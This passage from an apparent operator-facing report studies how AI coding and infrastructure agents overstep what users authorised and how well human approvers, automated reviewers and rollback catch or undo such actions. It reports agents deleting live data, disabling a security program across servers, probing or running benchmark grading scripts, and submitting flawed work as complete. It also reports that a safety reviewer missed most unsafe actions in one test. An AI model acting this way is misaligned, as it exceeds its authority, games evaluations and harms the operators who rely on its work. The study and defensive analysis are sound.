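Qu and colleagues take this as a warning that when a test prompt states the limits, an agent can follow them without working out any for itself. A perfect score on such a test shows that the agent obeys stated limits, but an operator whose engineers write one-line requests learns little from it.

*SNARE* (2026) searched for this kind of behaviour more widely, testing four coding agents with five models. Of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks, 19.51 percent went beyond what the user had authorised, and the worst combination of agent and model did so almost 12 times as often as the best. The search favoured the scenarios that most often caused trouble for each combination, so the overall rate is higher than ordinary work would produce. The difference between combinations is more informative, because it means an operator's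 choice of agent and model matters a great deal.

Staff can learn to write clearer requests by routinely naming the target, but this has limits because the requests most likely to go wrong are the ones that seemed clear to the person who typed them. The shop's engineer, for example, thinks there is only one old test database and sees no reason to give its full name.

### What the model and the harness can add

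Ji and colleagues want developers to reward models for asking when the target is unclear and acting when it is clear, with a higher bar for broad or irreversible actions. The gains on destructive-action tests suggest that developers can train much of this behavior. Codex-5.1-mini's results show why training should reward asking the right questions, not just asking more questions.

A harness can make an agent check with the user whether or not the model is in doubt. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) says that harnesses turn text predictors into agents that may act without checking back. The harness is therefore also a natural place to restore that check. Ji and colleagues recommend a prominent tool for asking the user, a compulsory confirmation form for irreversible or broad actions, and a final check that rejects an empty message or a vague dry-run report.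 For deletions, a harness could go further and search for every object that matches the user's words. If it found orders-test and orders-test-2, it could show the engineer both names, however confident the model was. This would fail if the search missed one of them, but spotting the ambiguity would no longer depend on the model's judgement alone.

Ji and colleagues suggest that the operating system intercept the calls behind destructive commands and block them or require confirmation. This would add a limit outside the model to guard against poor judgement when both the model and the harness are wrong. On present evidence, that is sensible for running services, where the agents they tested exceeded their scope most often. They consider full autonomy reasonable for tasks confined to one object in a development system.

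### The missing comparison with people

None of these experiments gave the same instructions to human operators. GitLab's engineer knew exactly which directory he wanted to empty but emptied it on the wrong server, so people clearly make wrong-target mistakes. His mistake doesn't show how people handle unclear instructions. Most engineers told only to remove "the old one" would probably ask which branch was meant before deleting anything, but nobody has measured how many would.

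A fair test would give on-call engineers a sample of the UnderSpecBench prompts, with the same tools and scoring as the agents, and let both ask questions of a colleague who knows the answer. It would also need a second round with company records available, because an engineer usually knows who owns a branch and what happened last week, and an agent without that knowledge is at a disadvantage unrelated to judgement. If engineers overstepped on 5 of 100 vague requests, compared with 54 for the agents, that would be a strong reason to keep agents away from such work. If engineers overstepped on 40, the company would gain more from changing how its staff write requests.

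Operators also lack data on how often real requests are unclear. UnderSpecBench gives every level of clarity equal weight, so only a quarter of its prompts name the target fully. The vaguest requests may be rare on a team that works from detailed tickets but make up nearly all of what a team types into a chat window during an outage.

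## Do people or automated reviewers catch dangerous commands?

An agent that doesn't notice it is guessing will not ask for help, so its wrong command runs unless a person or an automated reviewer stops it. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code partly because the mode's automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's tests. In an independent test, the same reviewer missed most of the unsafe actions.

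### What approval rates can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. In an August article, it put the figure at 97 percent and reported that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude submitted for approval.

Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone can't show that many users click through without checking, although Anthropic reads it as a sign that they do. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 approval prompts are for dangerous commands. A careful engineer who rejects nine of them and nothing else lets one dangerous command through and approves 99.1 percent of prompts. A colleague who approves everything without reading it lets all ten through, but has an approval rate only 0.9 percentage points higher.

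OpenAI's reviewer for Codex is an example of a reviewer that approves most actions but still checks them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it approved 99.1 percent of the actions it received in OpenAI's own work, but rejected 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped.

Many of the plan rejections probably had nothing to do with danger, since a user may reject a plan because it builds the wrong feature. But they do suggest that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them.

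Users' settings and developers' own reports give better evidence of inattention. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or changing production settings, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61 percent, among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code. It was 70 percent among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43 percent among those who did not. This gap remained after an adjustment for how much developers used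 agents, though it may still arise because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts.

These are self-reports from volunteers, and approving without reading has several possible causes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Some people also supervise by interrupting the agent. According to usage data that Wu and colleagues cite, experienced Claude Code users do this more often than new users, though they also approve actions automatically more often.

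### Anthropic's comparison of people and its reviewer

Anthropic measured how often people miss dangerous commands by inserting commands known to be dangerous into a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

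The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Asking the tester as well as auto mode would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943, because testers caught just 5 percent of the commands that auto mode allowed. They caught about 15 percent of those it blocked.

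Testers also rejected fewer of the planted commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the study's design probably understates how well a good operations engineer would do. The testers had no database of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that nothing in a study environment mattered. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent, so the 89 percent means little unless we also know how often auto mode blocks harmless work. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the shop's command to delete orders-test looks ordinary.

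Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that 11 percent of the planted commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This agrees with the earlier finding but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions.

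### Why people miss rare dangers

The decline over a session fits 75 years of psychological research reviewed in *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). That research began with Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which people became less likely to detect brief targets the longer they kept watch. Researchers suggest that watchers may become less able to tell targets from everything else, or may start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Under the second explanation, an engineer who has approved 50 harmless commands may still be able to recognise a bad one but need a more obvious sign to stop and look.

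People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the problem also affects trained searchers such as radiologists and airport security staff, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce.

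Rarity may also help explain why people did much better in another test of approval prompts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made decisions on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, they rejected 45 percent of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6 percent in Anthropic's study. The two studies used different commands, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, Hossain's volunteers saw unsafe requests often and had no other task, while an engineer whose agent issues one destructive command a month works in conditions much closer to those of Anthropic's testers.

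People may not notice that they have stopped paying close attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 36 people in which a coding agent sometimes produced faulty code that passed every visible check. Participants often missed these faults while feeling highly confident, but readily found faults that made a check fail. Deleting the wrong database usually produces a success message, so the engineer gets no such warning.

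### Why one test found 17 percent missed and another 81 percent

The 17 percent comes from Anthropic's March tests, in which the reviewer missed nine of 52 real overeager actions. It also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and blocked about 40 (0.4 percent) of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include actions that nobody noticed.

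*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test, came a few weeks later. Its lead author also led the UnderSpecBench study. The test gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine operations work. One asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster that also held similarly named jobs it had to leave alone. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many objects they could match and whether they concerned a high-impact system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 changes, and a change counted as unsafe if it touched anything the request had not authorised.

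| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Safe actions | 22 | 89 | 111 |
| Total | 49 | 204 | 253 |

Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 dangerous actions (81 percent) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (20 percent). Nearly half of the actions it blocked were safe. It made the right decision on 116 of the 253 actions, only five more than if it had allowed everything. The share of requests that the agent completed safely rose from 29.7 percent without a reviewer to 32.8 percent with one.

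Part of the difference from Anthropic's figure comes from changes the reviewer never received. Of the 253 changes, 93 belonged to a category that auto mode allows without review. These included 51 unsafe actions, all of which count as misses. The reviewer also performed poorly on the 160 changes it did examine, missing 64 of 91 unsafe actions (70 percent) and blocking 22 of 69 safe ones (32 percent).

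The choice of tasks matters more. The results for the four kinds of work were very uneven:

| Task | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Deleting branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Cancelling jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |

Deleting stored files accounted for more than half of the unsafe actions, and without that task the overall miss rate would have been 64 percent. Ji and colleagues also deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones, so more than half of all attempted changes were unsafe, a far higher share than in ordinary work. Without the results of the agent's lookups, the reviewer often could not tell who owned a job. It missed 94 percent of unsafe actions when the request concerned a single target and 78 percent when the request covered a wide range, though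 the mix of tasks explains some of that gap. The reviewer would tend to let through a command that deletes one wrong database.

The two tests also use different definitions of danger. Anthropic's cases were actions that somebody had refused or flagged. Ji and colleagues applied a mechanical rule based on the ticket, the owner and the environment. Under that rule, deleting a colleague's minor file is as unsafe as restarting the wrong production service. Claude Opus labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, so the definition of an unsafe action matters much more than mistakes in applying it.

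Ji and colleagues say that their rate is not comparable with Anthropic's and does not predict performance in ordinary use. The 17 percent figure better indicates how the reviewer handles blatant oversteps in everyday coding. The 81 percent figure suggests a risk when requests are vague and the right and wrong targets look alike, which is common in infrastructure work. Both figures describe the reviewer as it was in spring 2026, and Anthropic has changed it since.

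### Showing the reviewer what a command does

One of those changes suggests that the reviewer had struggled because it lacked context about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more of this context. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

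Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested the value of such facts more directly. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command runs a project script that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless script, so no one who reads only the request and command can tell the two versions apart.

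Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files it changes and what connections it attempts. A model then reads a short report of these effects and decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. In Claude Code, 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm when auto mode was the approver, compared with 6.9 percent when Caper was. Caper blocked only 2 percent of the matching safe tasks. Both approvers used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra evidence, but the figures do not describe auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

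Having a model predict a script's effects worked much less well than observing them. In Caper's own harness, predictions reduced harm to 3.9 percent, but the approver blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins because the predictions left the script's effects uncertain. With observed effects, harm was 7.8 percent and the approver blocked 1 percent of the safe twins.

This method is only partly useful for infrastructure agents. Caper can undo changes to files in its isolated copy, but it cannot undo a request that has reached a cloud provider, so it disconnects the network. It could show that a script tries to contact the provider, but not that orders-test serves the refunds page.

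People benefit from better evidence as well. Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, each with 20 volunteers:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
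| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoices several steps earlier. The last screen explains this in one sentence above the buttons. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Any further gain from arranging them is uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

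### Fewer, larger and better-informed approvals

Since attention fades with repetition, an operator should ask people to make far fewer decisions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The automated reviewer rejected only seven of them. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases, and a person had to decide the remaining three. A person with three decisions can spend several minutes on each, and dangerous requests should be much more common among those three than among the original 720.

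The 713 actions that the reviewer approved are the weak point, because no person looks at them. The operator can still require human approval for every deletion, but Anthropic's comparison suggests that this adds little protection if the engineer sees only the command that the reviewer was given.

Engineers can also make fewer decisions by approving a whole plan at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some agents already work this way, but most approval prompts in commercial products still show a raw command on one line. A plan lets the engineer judge the steps together as well as individually. At DataTalks.Club, the length of Terraform's plan alerted the owner to a problem, but the bare command "terraform destroy" did not.

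But a plan, like a command, can be approved with the wrong target. If the shop's engineer approves a plan whose second step is "delete the old test database", the agent still has to choose between orders-test and orders-test-2, and the engineer has already approved the deletion. The plan should therefore give full identifiers, and the harness should require the engineer's approval again if the agent departs from them. Many developers would accept such interruptions. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65 percent wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted this when instructions were ambiguous.

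The facts about the target should come from outside the agent, both for plans and for single commands. An operator can then check whether the approval step works by copying Anthropic's method: occasionally planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous command and counting how many the staff reject. This would measure how often the operator's own staff miss dangerous commands, which an approval rate can't show.

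## What remains after an agent stops, and how much can be undone?

When a reviewer misses a bad command, the agent can finish its task, report success and stop, leaving an error that nobody notices for days. The error may be in the infrastructure, such as a changed setting or an open port. It may also be in the memory, saved settings or credentials that the agent carries into later work. To undo the agent's work, an operator has to keep track of changes in both places, and a database backup may not cover either.

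### Two errors that surface days later

Suppose the online shop's agent does two jobs on a Monday. It repairs a broken connection between the checkout program and the payment service, and it looks for unused databases.

| Day | Error in the infrastructure | Error in the agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The agent corrects a network setting on the running server, but not in the file the server reads at start-up. Payments work again. | The agent finds that no service uses orders-test and saves a dated note. The note is correct. |
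| Tuesday | Payments look normal. | The harness condenses the agent's notes. "No service used orders-test on Monday" becomes "orders-test is unused". |
| Wednesday | Payments look normal. | A colleague connects orders-test to the refunds page. |
| Friday | The server restarts to install a security patch and loads the old setting. Payments fail. | An engineer asks a new session to free some storage. The agent reads the note and deletes orders-test. Refunds fail. |

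The engineer on call on Friday will probably blame the security patch, because it was the last thing to change. Removing the patch won't help, since the server will load the old network setting again. The refunds failure is even harder to trace, because Monday's check was correct and the only mistake was leaving a date out of a summary.

Credentials can outlast their purpose in the same way. If an engineer gives the agent a production credential for a repair on Monday and the harness saves it in a settings file, the agent can still use it in a session on Friday to delete resources it should no longer be able to access.

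Stopping an agent does not remove what it has started. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service that runs isolated environments for training agents. In a stress test, cancelled requests left at least 4,181 surplus pods (small groups of containers) near the end of the job. The service's cleanup code caused this, not an agent's decision, so operators also need to check what the surrounding software leaves behind.

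### When the next agent trusts unfinished work

*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used software tasks to test whether a later agent would find problems left by an earlier one, a situation similar to Monday's unsaved setting. The study collected 198 cases in which an agent had submitted flawed work as complete. Most involved code repositories, and 33 involved whole machines, including installed software and running programs. Five recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, then received the original request and the flawed work, with no sign that the earlier attempt had failed.

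The models' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower on the repositories, and 20.6 to 34.9 points lower on the machines, than when they started the same tasks from scratch. In most of the failed repository runs (58.9 to 88.2 percent, depending on the model), exactly the same hidden tests failed at the end as at the beginning. The same models passed most of those tests when they started from scratch. Li and colleagues conclude that the models relied on the inherited work to decide what was left to do, and did not check that work against the request.

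The flawed work was easy to trust because the typical repository already passed 98.4 percent of its tests. The experiment used only flawed work, so it does not measure how often agents inherit such problems. It still gives good reason not to rely on an agent to find its predecessor's mistakes.

### What a stored record needs

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents whose behaviour depends on earlier sessions. It argues that, besides its content, a stored record should show who authorised its use, where it applies, how it may change, where it came from, which decisions it has influenced, when the agent wrote it, and whether it is evidence or, say, a standing instruction. Most memory systems explicitly represent only the content.

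The survey sets five requirements for stored state, which the table applies to the shop.

| Requirement | What it demands | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A record may influence an action only while a current permission covers it | Friday's session cannot use Monday's production credential |
| Scope | No step may silently widen where a record applies | A note about staging cannot justify a deletion in production |
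| Deletion | Deleting a record also removes the summaries and copies made from it | Deleting Monday's note also removes "orders-test is unused" |
| Origin | A summary keeps enough of its source for someone to check it | The summary keeps Monday's date |
| Rollback | Each action points back to the records that justified it | An engineer who finds the outdated note can list every deletion that relied on it |

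The deletion and rollback requirements depend on the origin requirement. If nothing links the summary to Monday's note, an engineer can delete the note and leave the summary in use. Another survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), measures a rollback's completeness by counting the derived items that have been discovered. A rollback can therefore count as complete while an undiscovered summary still misleads the agent.

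Restoring an agent's memory can also cause new errors. Suppose the agent refunds a customer, and an engineer then restores its memory to a point before the refund. The agent now has no record of the payment and may send it again with slightly different wording, so the payment service treats it as a new request. Ding and colleagues cite research that recommends recording irreversible effects and giving the agent the recorded result instead of letting it repeat the request.

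Research on rolling back stored state is scarce. Of the 435 works Ding and colleagues collected, 269 deal with retrieving stored state, 66 with forgetting it and only 27 with rolling it back. None reports how often recovery from a corrupted record succeeds or what resources it takes. The collection is not exhaustive, but Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and deletion, which strengthens the evidence of a shortage. The 27 works on rollback cover three different abilities: correcting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished job, and reversing an effect outside the agent. The last matters most for infrastructure, and fewer than 27 works address it.

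The survey includes a small pilot that tested memory systems in nine scenarios, such as a revoked permission or a request to delete an address. A rule-based program built for the test met all 15 scored duties. Three ordinary designs that store the text of past events met seven, and a local installation of Mem0, a software package for agent memory, met three. The ordinary designs could usually detect that someone had deleted a value, but they had nowhere to record which permission was current. The main test used a small model, and nobody tried adding the missing fields to the ordinary designs, so the low scores may be easy to fix.

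### InfraBench: checking the system after the repair

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents leave behind in infrastructure. Its 12 tasks included restoring power to a server, repairing a damaged storage array and removing a crashed database node. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times, for a total of 648 attempts. The agents had full administrator rights, no human help and typically 30 minutes. Each attempt began on a freshly built system, and hidden checks examined the system's state afterwards.

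Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code had the highest average score, 89.2 percent, with credit for partial repairs. It completed every part of the task in 28 of 36 attempts (77.8 percent). The weakest combination averaged 45.5 percent. The test included no OpenAI models.

Gao and colleagues sorted many of the checks into three groups.

| Group | What the checks ask | Checks passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
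| Function | Does the service work now, with its data intact? | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability | Does the repair survive a restart or a fresh application of the configuration? | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup | Has the agent removed leftover files, outdated settings and signs of the incident? | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

The three rates cover different sets of tasks, not successive stages of the same repairs, so the table cannot show what share of working repairs lasted. The durability rate may rest on very few checks, since three checks, each run in all 54 attempts at a task, would produce 162 results.

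The 38.9 percent cleanup rate comes from only two tasks. One involved Slurm, a program that schedules work on a cluster of computers, and agents passed 188 of its 432 cleanup checks (44 percent). The other, Pelican, had one cleanup check per attempt, and agents passed it once in 54 attempts. Slurm accounts for almost 90 percent of the checks, and giving the two tasks equal weight would lower the rate to about 23 percent. Neither rate can be used to predict how often agents fail to clean up in a real company.

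The agents also worked without seeing the checks, so they may have missed some duties because nobody had stated them. An operator can easily address those omissions by listing the closing steps in the request.

### The Pelican incident

Pelican is software that research sites use to share data, and the task recreates a real incident at a university computing centre. Staff had rebuilt a data server, which gave it a new digital identity. The shared registry still held the old one, so users could not fetch their files. A full repair required making the registry trust the new identity, restoring the services that depended on it, and closing the incident.

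Some agents saw that the registry listed the server as "approved" and did not check the key behind that status, so the fault remained. Others corrected the key but made another server unreachable. After the strongest attempts, which passed 14 of 15 checks, users could fetch their data again, but the incident was still marked as open. Only one attempt, by Grok 4.5 in Cursor, closed the incident.

Leaving the marker matters because people and programs act on such records. An engineer might hold back other work because of an incident that is already over. A second agent might start repairing a service that works. If the operator had set up automatic rollback to trigger on the marker, the system would undo a good repair and cut users off again.

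### Diagnosis that destroys the evidence

An agent can also destroy the means of recovery before it tries to change anything. In one InfraBench task, agents had to recover a database using its write-ahead log, a file that holds recent changes until the database program merges them into the main file. Opening the database can trigger that merge and discard the pages needed for the recovery. In 13 of the 18 combinations, an agent made this kind of mistake at least once.

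When a system is damaged, it is safer to copy everything before running any diagnostic tool, even for something that seems as harmless as looking inside a database. An operator who requires a snapshot only before deletions would not have required one here.

### Why 27 flagged commands are not a risk rate

Gao and colleagues also used a language model to search the agents' logs for dangerous commands, and it flagged 27 of 16,511 (0.16 percent). Of these, 22 were attempts to find or use the benchmark's grading material, 19 of them in the database recovery task. One combination ran the grading script, and another downloaded the published solution twice. These attempts cast some doubt on the benchmark scores, but production systems don't have a grader for agents to probe.

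The other five commands are closer to what an operator would fear. Three were destructive file operations, including one that deleted live data from a database node. In the other two, agents switched off a security program throughout a seven-server installation because it was blocking one component.

Dividing 27, or five, by 16,511 does not give the chance that a command is dangerous, because the records keep only the flagged commands, and a command without a flag may be safe or may never have been reviewed. Logs survive for all 36 attempts by some combinations but for only one attempt by another. The audit also flagged destructive file operations in only two combinations, although 13 had made the mistake that can destroy a write-ahead log. The rate also depends on whether one counts commands or attempts, since the 27 commands fall in 16 of the 515 attempts with logs, or 3 percent.

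### Anthropic's estimate of irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimates how often agents take irreversible actions in ordinary use, which benchmarks can't show. It covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. Claude itself classified each call, using the instructions and conversation around it.

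About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls. Only 0.8 percent of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

The word "appeared" matters because Claude judged irreversibility from the conversation without inspecting the systems the agents acted on, so it could not check whether a deleted database had another copy. Privacy rules kept Anthropic from checking customers' data by hand, so it validated the method on internal data where it could. Those checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with human involvement is probably below 73 percent. Some of the calls were also probably tests or simulations.

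People disagree about reversibility too. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) labelled 536 agent tools on a five-level scale from no effect to irreversible. Sufi then rated 148 of them again, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. The new ratings matched the original labels in 75 cases and were stricter in 67, partly because they made different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. This suggests that a figure like 0.8 percent could change a lot with the definition, although the second rating was not an independent review.

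The 0.8 percent figure also covers more than infrastructure work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and the rest included customer service, sales and finance. A coding agent that makes hundreds of small edits also counts for far more in the sample than an agent that deletes one server. The share for infrastructure agents could therefore be higher or lower. Anthropic found that deploying fixes to production web applications was among the riskier kinds of work. It also found that people were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones.

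### A small share of many actions

In the sample alone, 0.8 percent amounts to about 8,000 actions. Suppose a company's agents make 50,000 tool calls a day and the same share applies:

50,000 × 0.008 = 400 irreversible actions a day, or 146,000 a year

If one in 1,000 of those calls is a mistake, the company makes 146 mistakes a year that no rollback can repair. The call volume and error rate are invented, but the same calculation applies to any large operator.

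We can't tell from the 73 percent figure how many of the 400 daily actions a person had checked, because it covers all tool calls, and people may supervise irreversible actions more or less closely than routine ones. The remaining 99.2 percent are not all safe either, because an action can look reversible to Claude even when the company has no backup and nobody has practised restoring one.

### How far an operator can rely on rollback

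Rollback is a reasonable main defence when a change affects one system that the operator controls, somebody notices the error quickly, and the earlier state is on record. It also helps if nobody has built on the change since. Waghmare and Sufi show how easily an undo goes wrong when somebody has:

- Restoring a saved file erased a colleague's later edit in all eight tests that included one.
- In a git project, a command meant to undo the agent's commit (a recorded set of changes) removed a colleague's newer commit from the current history and kept the agent's.
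- In a database, removing a table that the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had added to it later.

After the table was gone, the database matched its original state exactly, so a check comparing only the two states would have reported a perfect recovery. A more cautious procedure first looked for later changes and left the decision to a person if it found any. These were small tests on made-up files.

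The operator has to save more than data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested recovery procedure, which may need the earlier configuration, the traffic routing rules, and the agent's tool versions and memory snapshot.

Much less evidence supports relying on rollback when the operator finds the error late, when the agent has saved it to memory, or when the error has affected outside systems. STRATUS and UndoBench measured recovery soon after a fault in test environments. InfraBench measured whether repairs lasted, not whether anyone could reverse them. *PrecogUI* (2026), a study of agents that operate apps through their screens, reports recovery rates, but its tests of autonomous operation reasonably exclude purchases and sent messages, which are the hardest actions to undo.

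Operators lack a measure of how often they can fully recover from a wrong change discovered days later. A researcher could make known errors in a copy of a real system, let ordinary work continue for a day, a week or a month, and then ask the staff to undo them. The researcher should measure how much of the error the staff removed, how much of the later work survived, and how much time and money the recovery took. The researcher should also start a new agent session afterwards to see whether it still acts on the deleted information. Companies that already rehearse restoring their backups could collect much of this data themselves. The shop could then replace the invented 98 percent in its backup calculation with a measured success rate for each length of delay.

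## Can audit and regulatory duties be met when an agent makes the change?

A bank or a power company must be able to show who requested, approved and made a change, even if the change caused no harm or can be undone. An auditor who finds a harmless change that nobody approved reports a failed control, because the next unapproved change could be fraudulent. The Five Eyes agencies list loss of accountability among the risks of agents, and for a regulated company that loss can itself be a breach.

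### One change to a bank's ledger program

Suppose a bank is based in the EU and has shares listed in New York. Every night, a program copies the day's card payments into the ledger the bank uses to prepare its accounts. The program has started to crash, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent finds that the program crashes whenever two payments have the same reference number, so it proposes skipping the second payment. The proposal then goes through the bank's change control.

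| Step | What the bank expects | How an agent upsets it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The ticket describes the change and the reason for it | The ticket says "fix the crash"; the agent chose to skip payments |
| Assessment | Somebody who knows the ledger judges the risk | The agent may not know that two genuine payments can share a number |
| Writing and testing | The log names the author | If the agent uses the engineer's login, the log names her |
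| Approval | A second person checks the change | The engineer who asked for it may see herself as the second person |
| Release | The approved version goes live | An agent with production access can edit the program after approval |
| Later review | The author can explain the change | The session is over, and the developer may have retired the model |

### Whose name is in the log

When an agent logs in as a person, the logs cannot show which of the two acted. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, compares this practice to giving someone else your password, and its members report seeing it at private equity firms. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that the practice undermines non-repudiation, meaning evidence that keeps a person from plausibly denying an action or approval. The bank's engineer could truthfully say that she never wrote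 the line that skips payments, but the log would not show whether this was true.

Even if the agent has its own identity, the bank also needs to know who sent it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of KloudStax recommends that an agent working for one person attach that person's identity to each request. The agent can then do only what both it and that person are allowed to do, and the logs show both names. He also recommends separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it. At the bank, the agent could write and test the new version, but only the release system could put it into production.

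An agent's name is also not enough to identify it if the software behind the name changes. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes short-lived identities tied to a signature of the agent's current code and model, which the operator checks at every critical operation. An auditor could then tell which version made the change. This is harder when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the bank cannot compute a signature of a model it does not hold and has to record the version name the developer reports.

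### Who may approve an agent's change

Many engineers ask an agent for a change and then review the result themselves, which may not count as separation of duties. The detailed rules under DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, require the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request and implement it. If an engineer at a bank asks an agent for a fix, somebody else has to approve it.

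If a second agent reviews the change but the same engineer configures both agents, she controls both halves of the process. Separation of duties is meant to prevent fraud as well as error by forcing a dishonest employee to find an accomplice, so the bank should count the people in control, not the programs. A reviewing agent that another team runs, with settings the engineer cannot change, would be more independent. DORA does not expressly require a human to approve every change, but the bank would have to persuade its supervisor that such a reviewer is adequate, and a named person would still be accountable for it.

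Adding more human approvals can weaken the audit evidence, because people who face constant prompts stop reading them. *Back to the Future* warns that this defeats the accountability the approvals were meant to provide. An auditor should therefore check whether an approval exists, how many changes the approver handled that day, and what the approval screen showed.

### Why the model's reasoning is not the record

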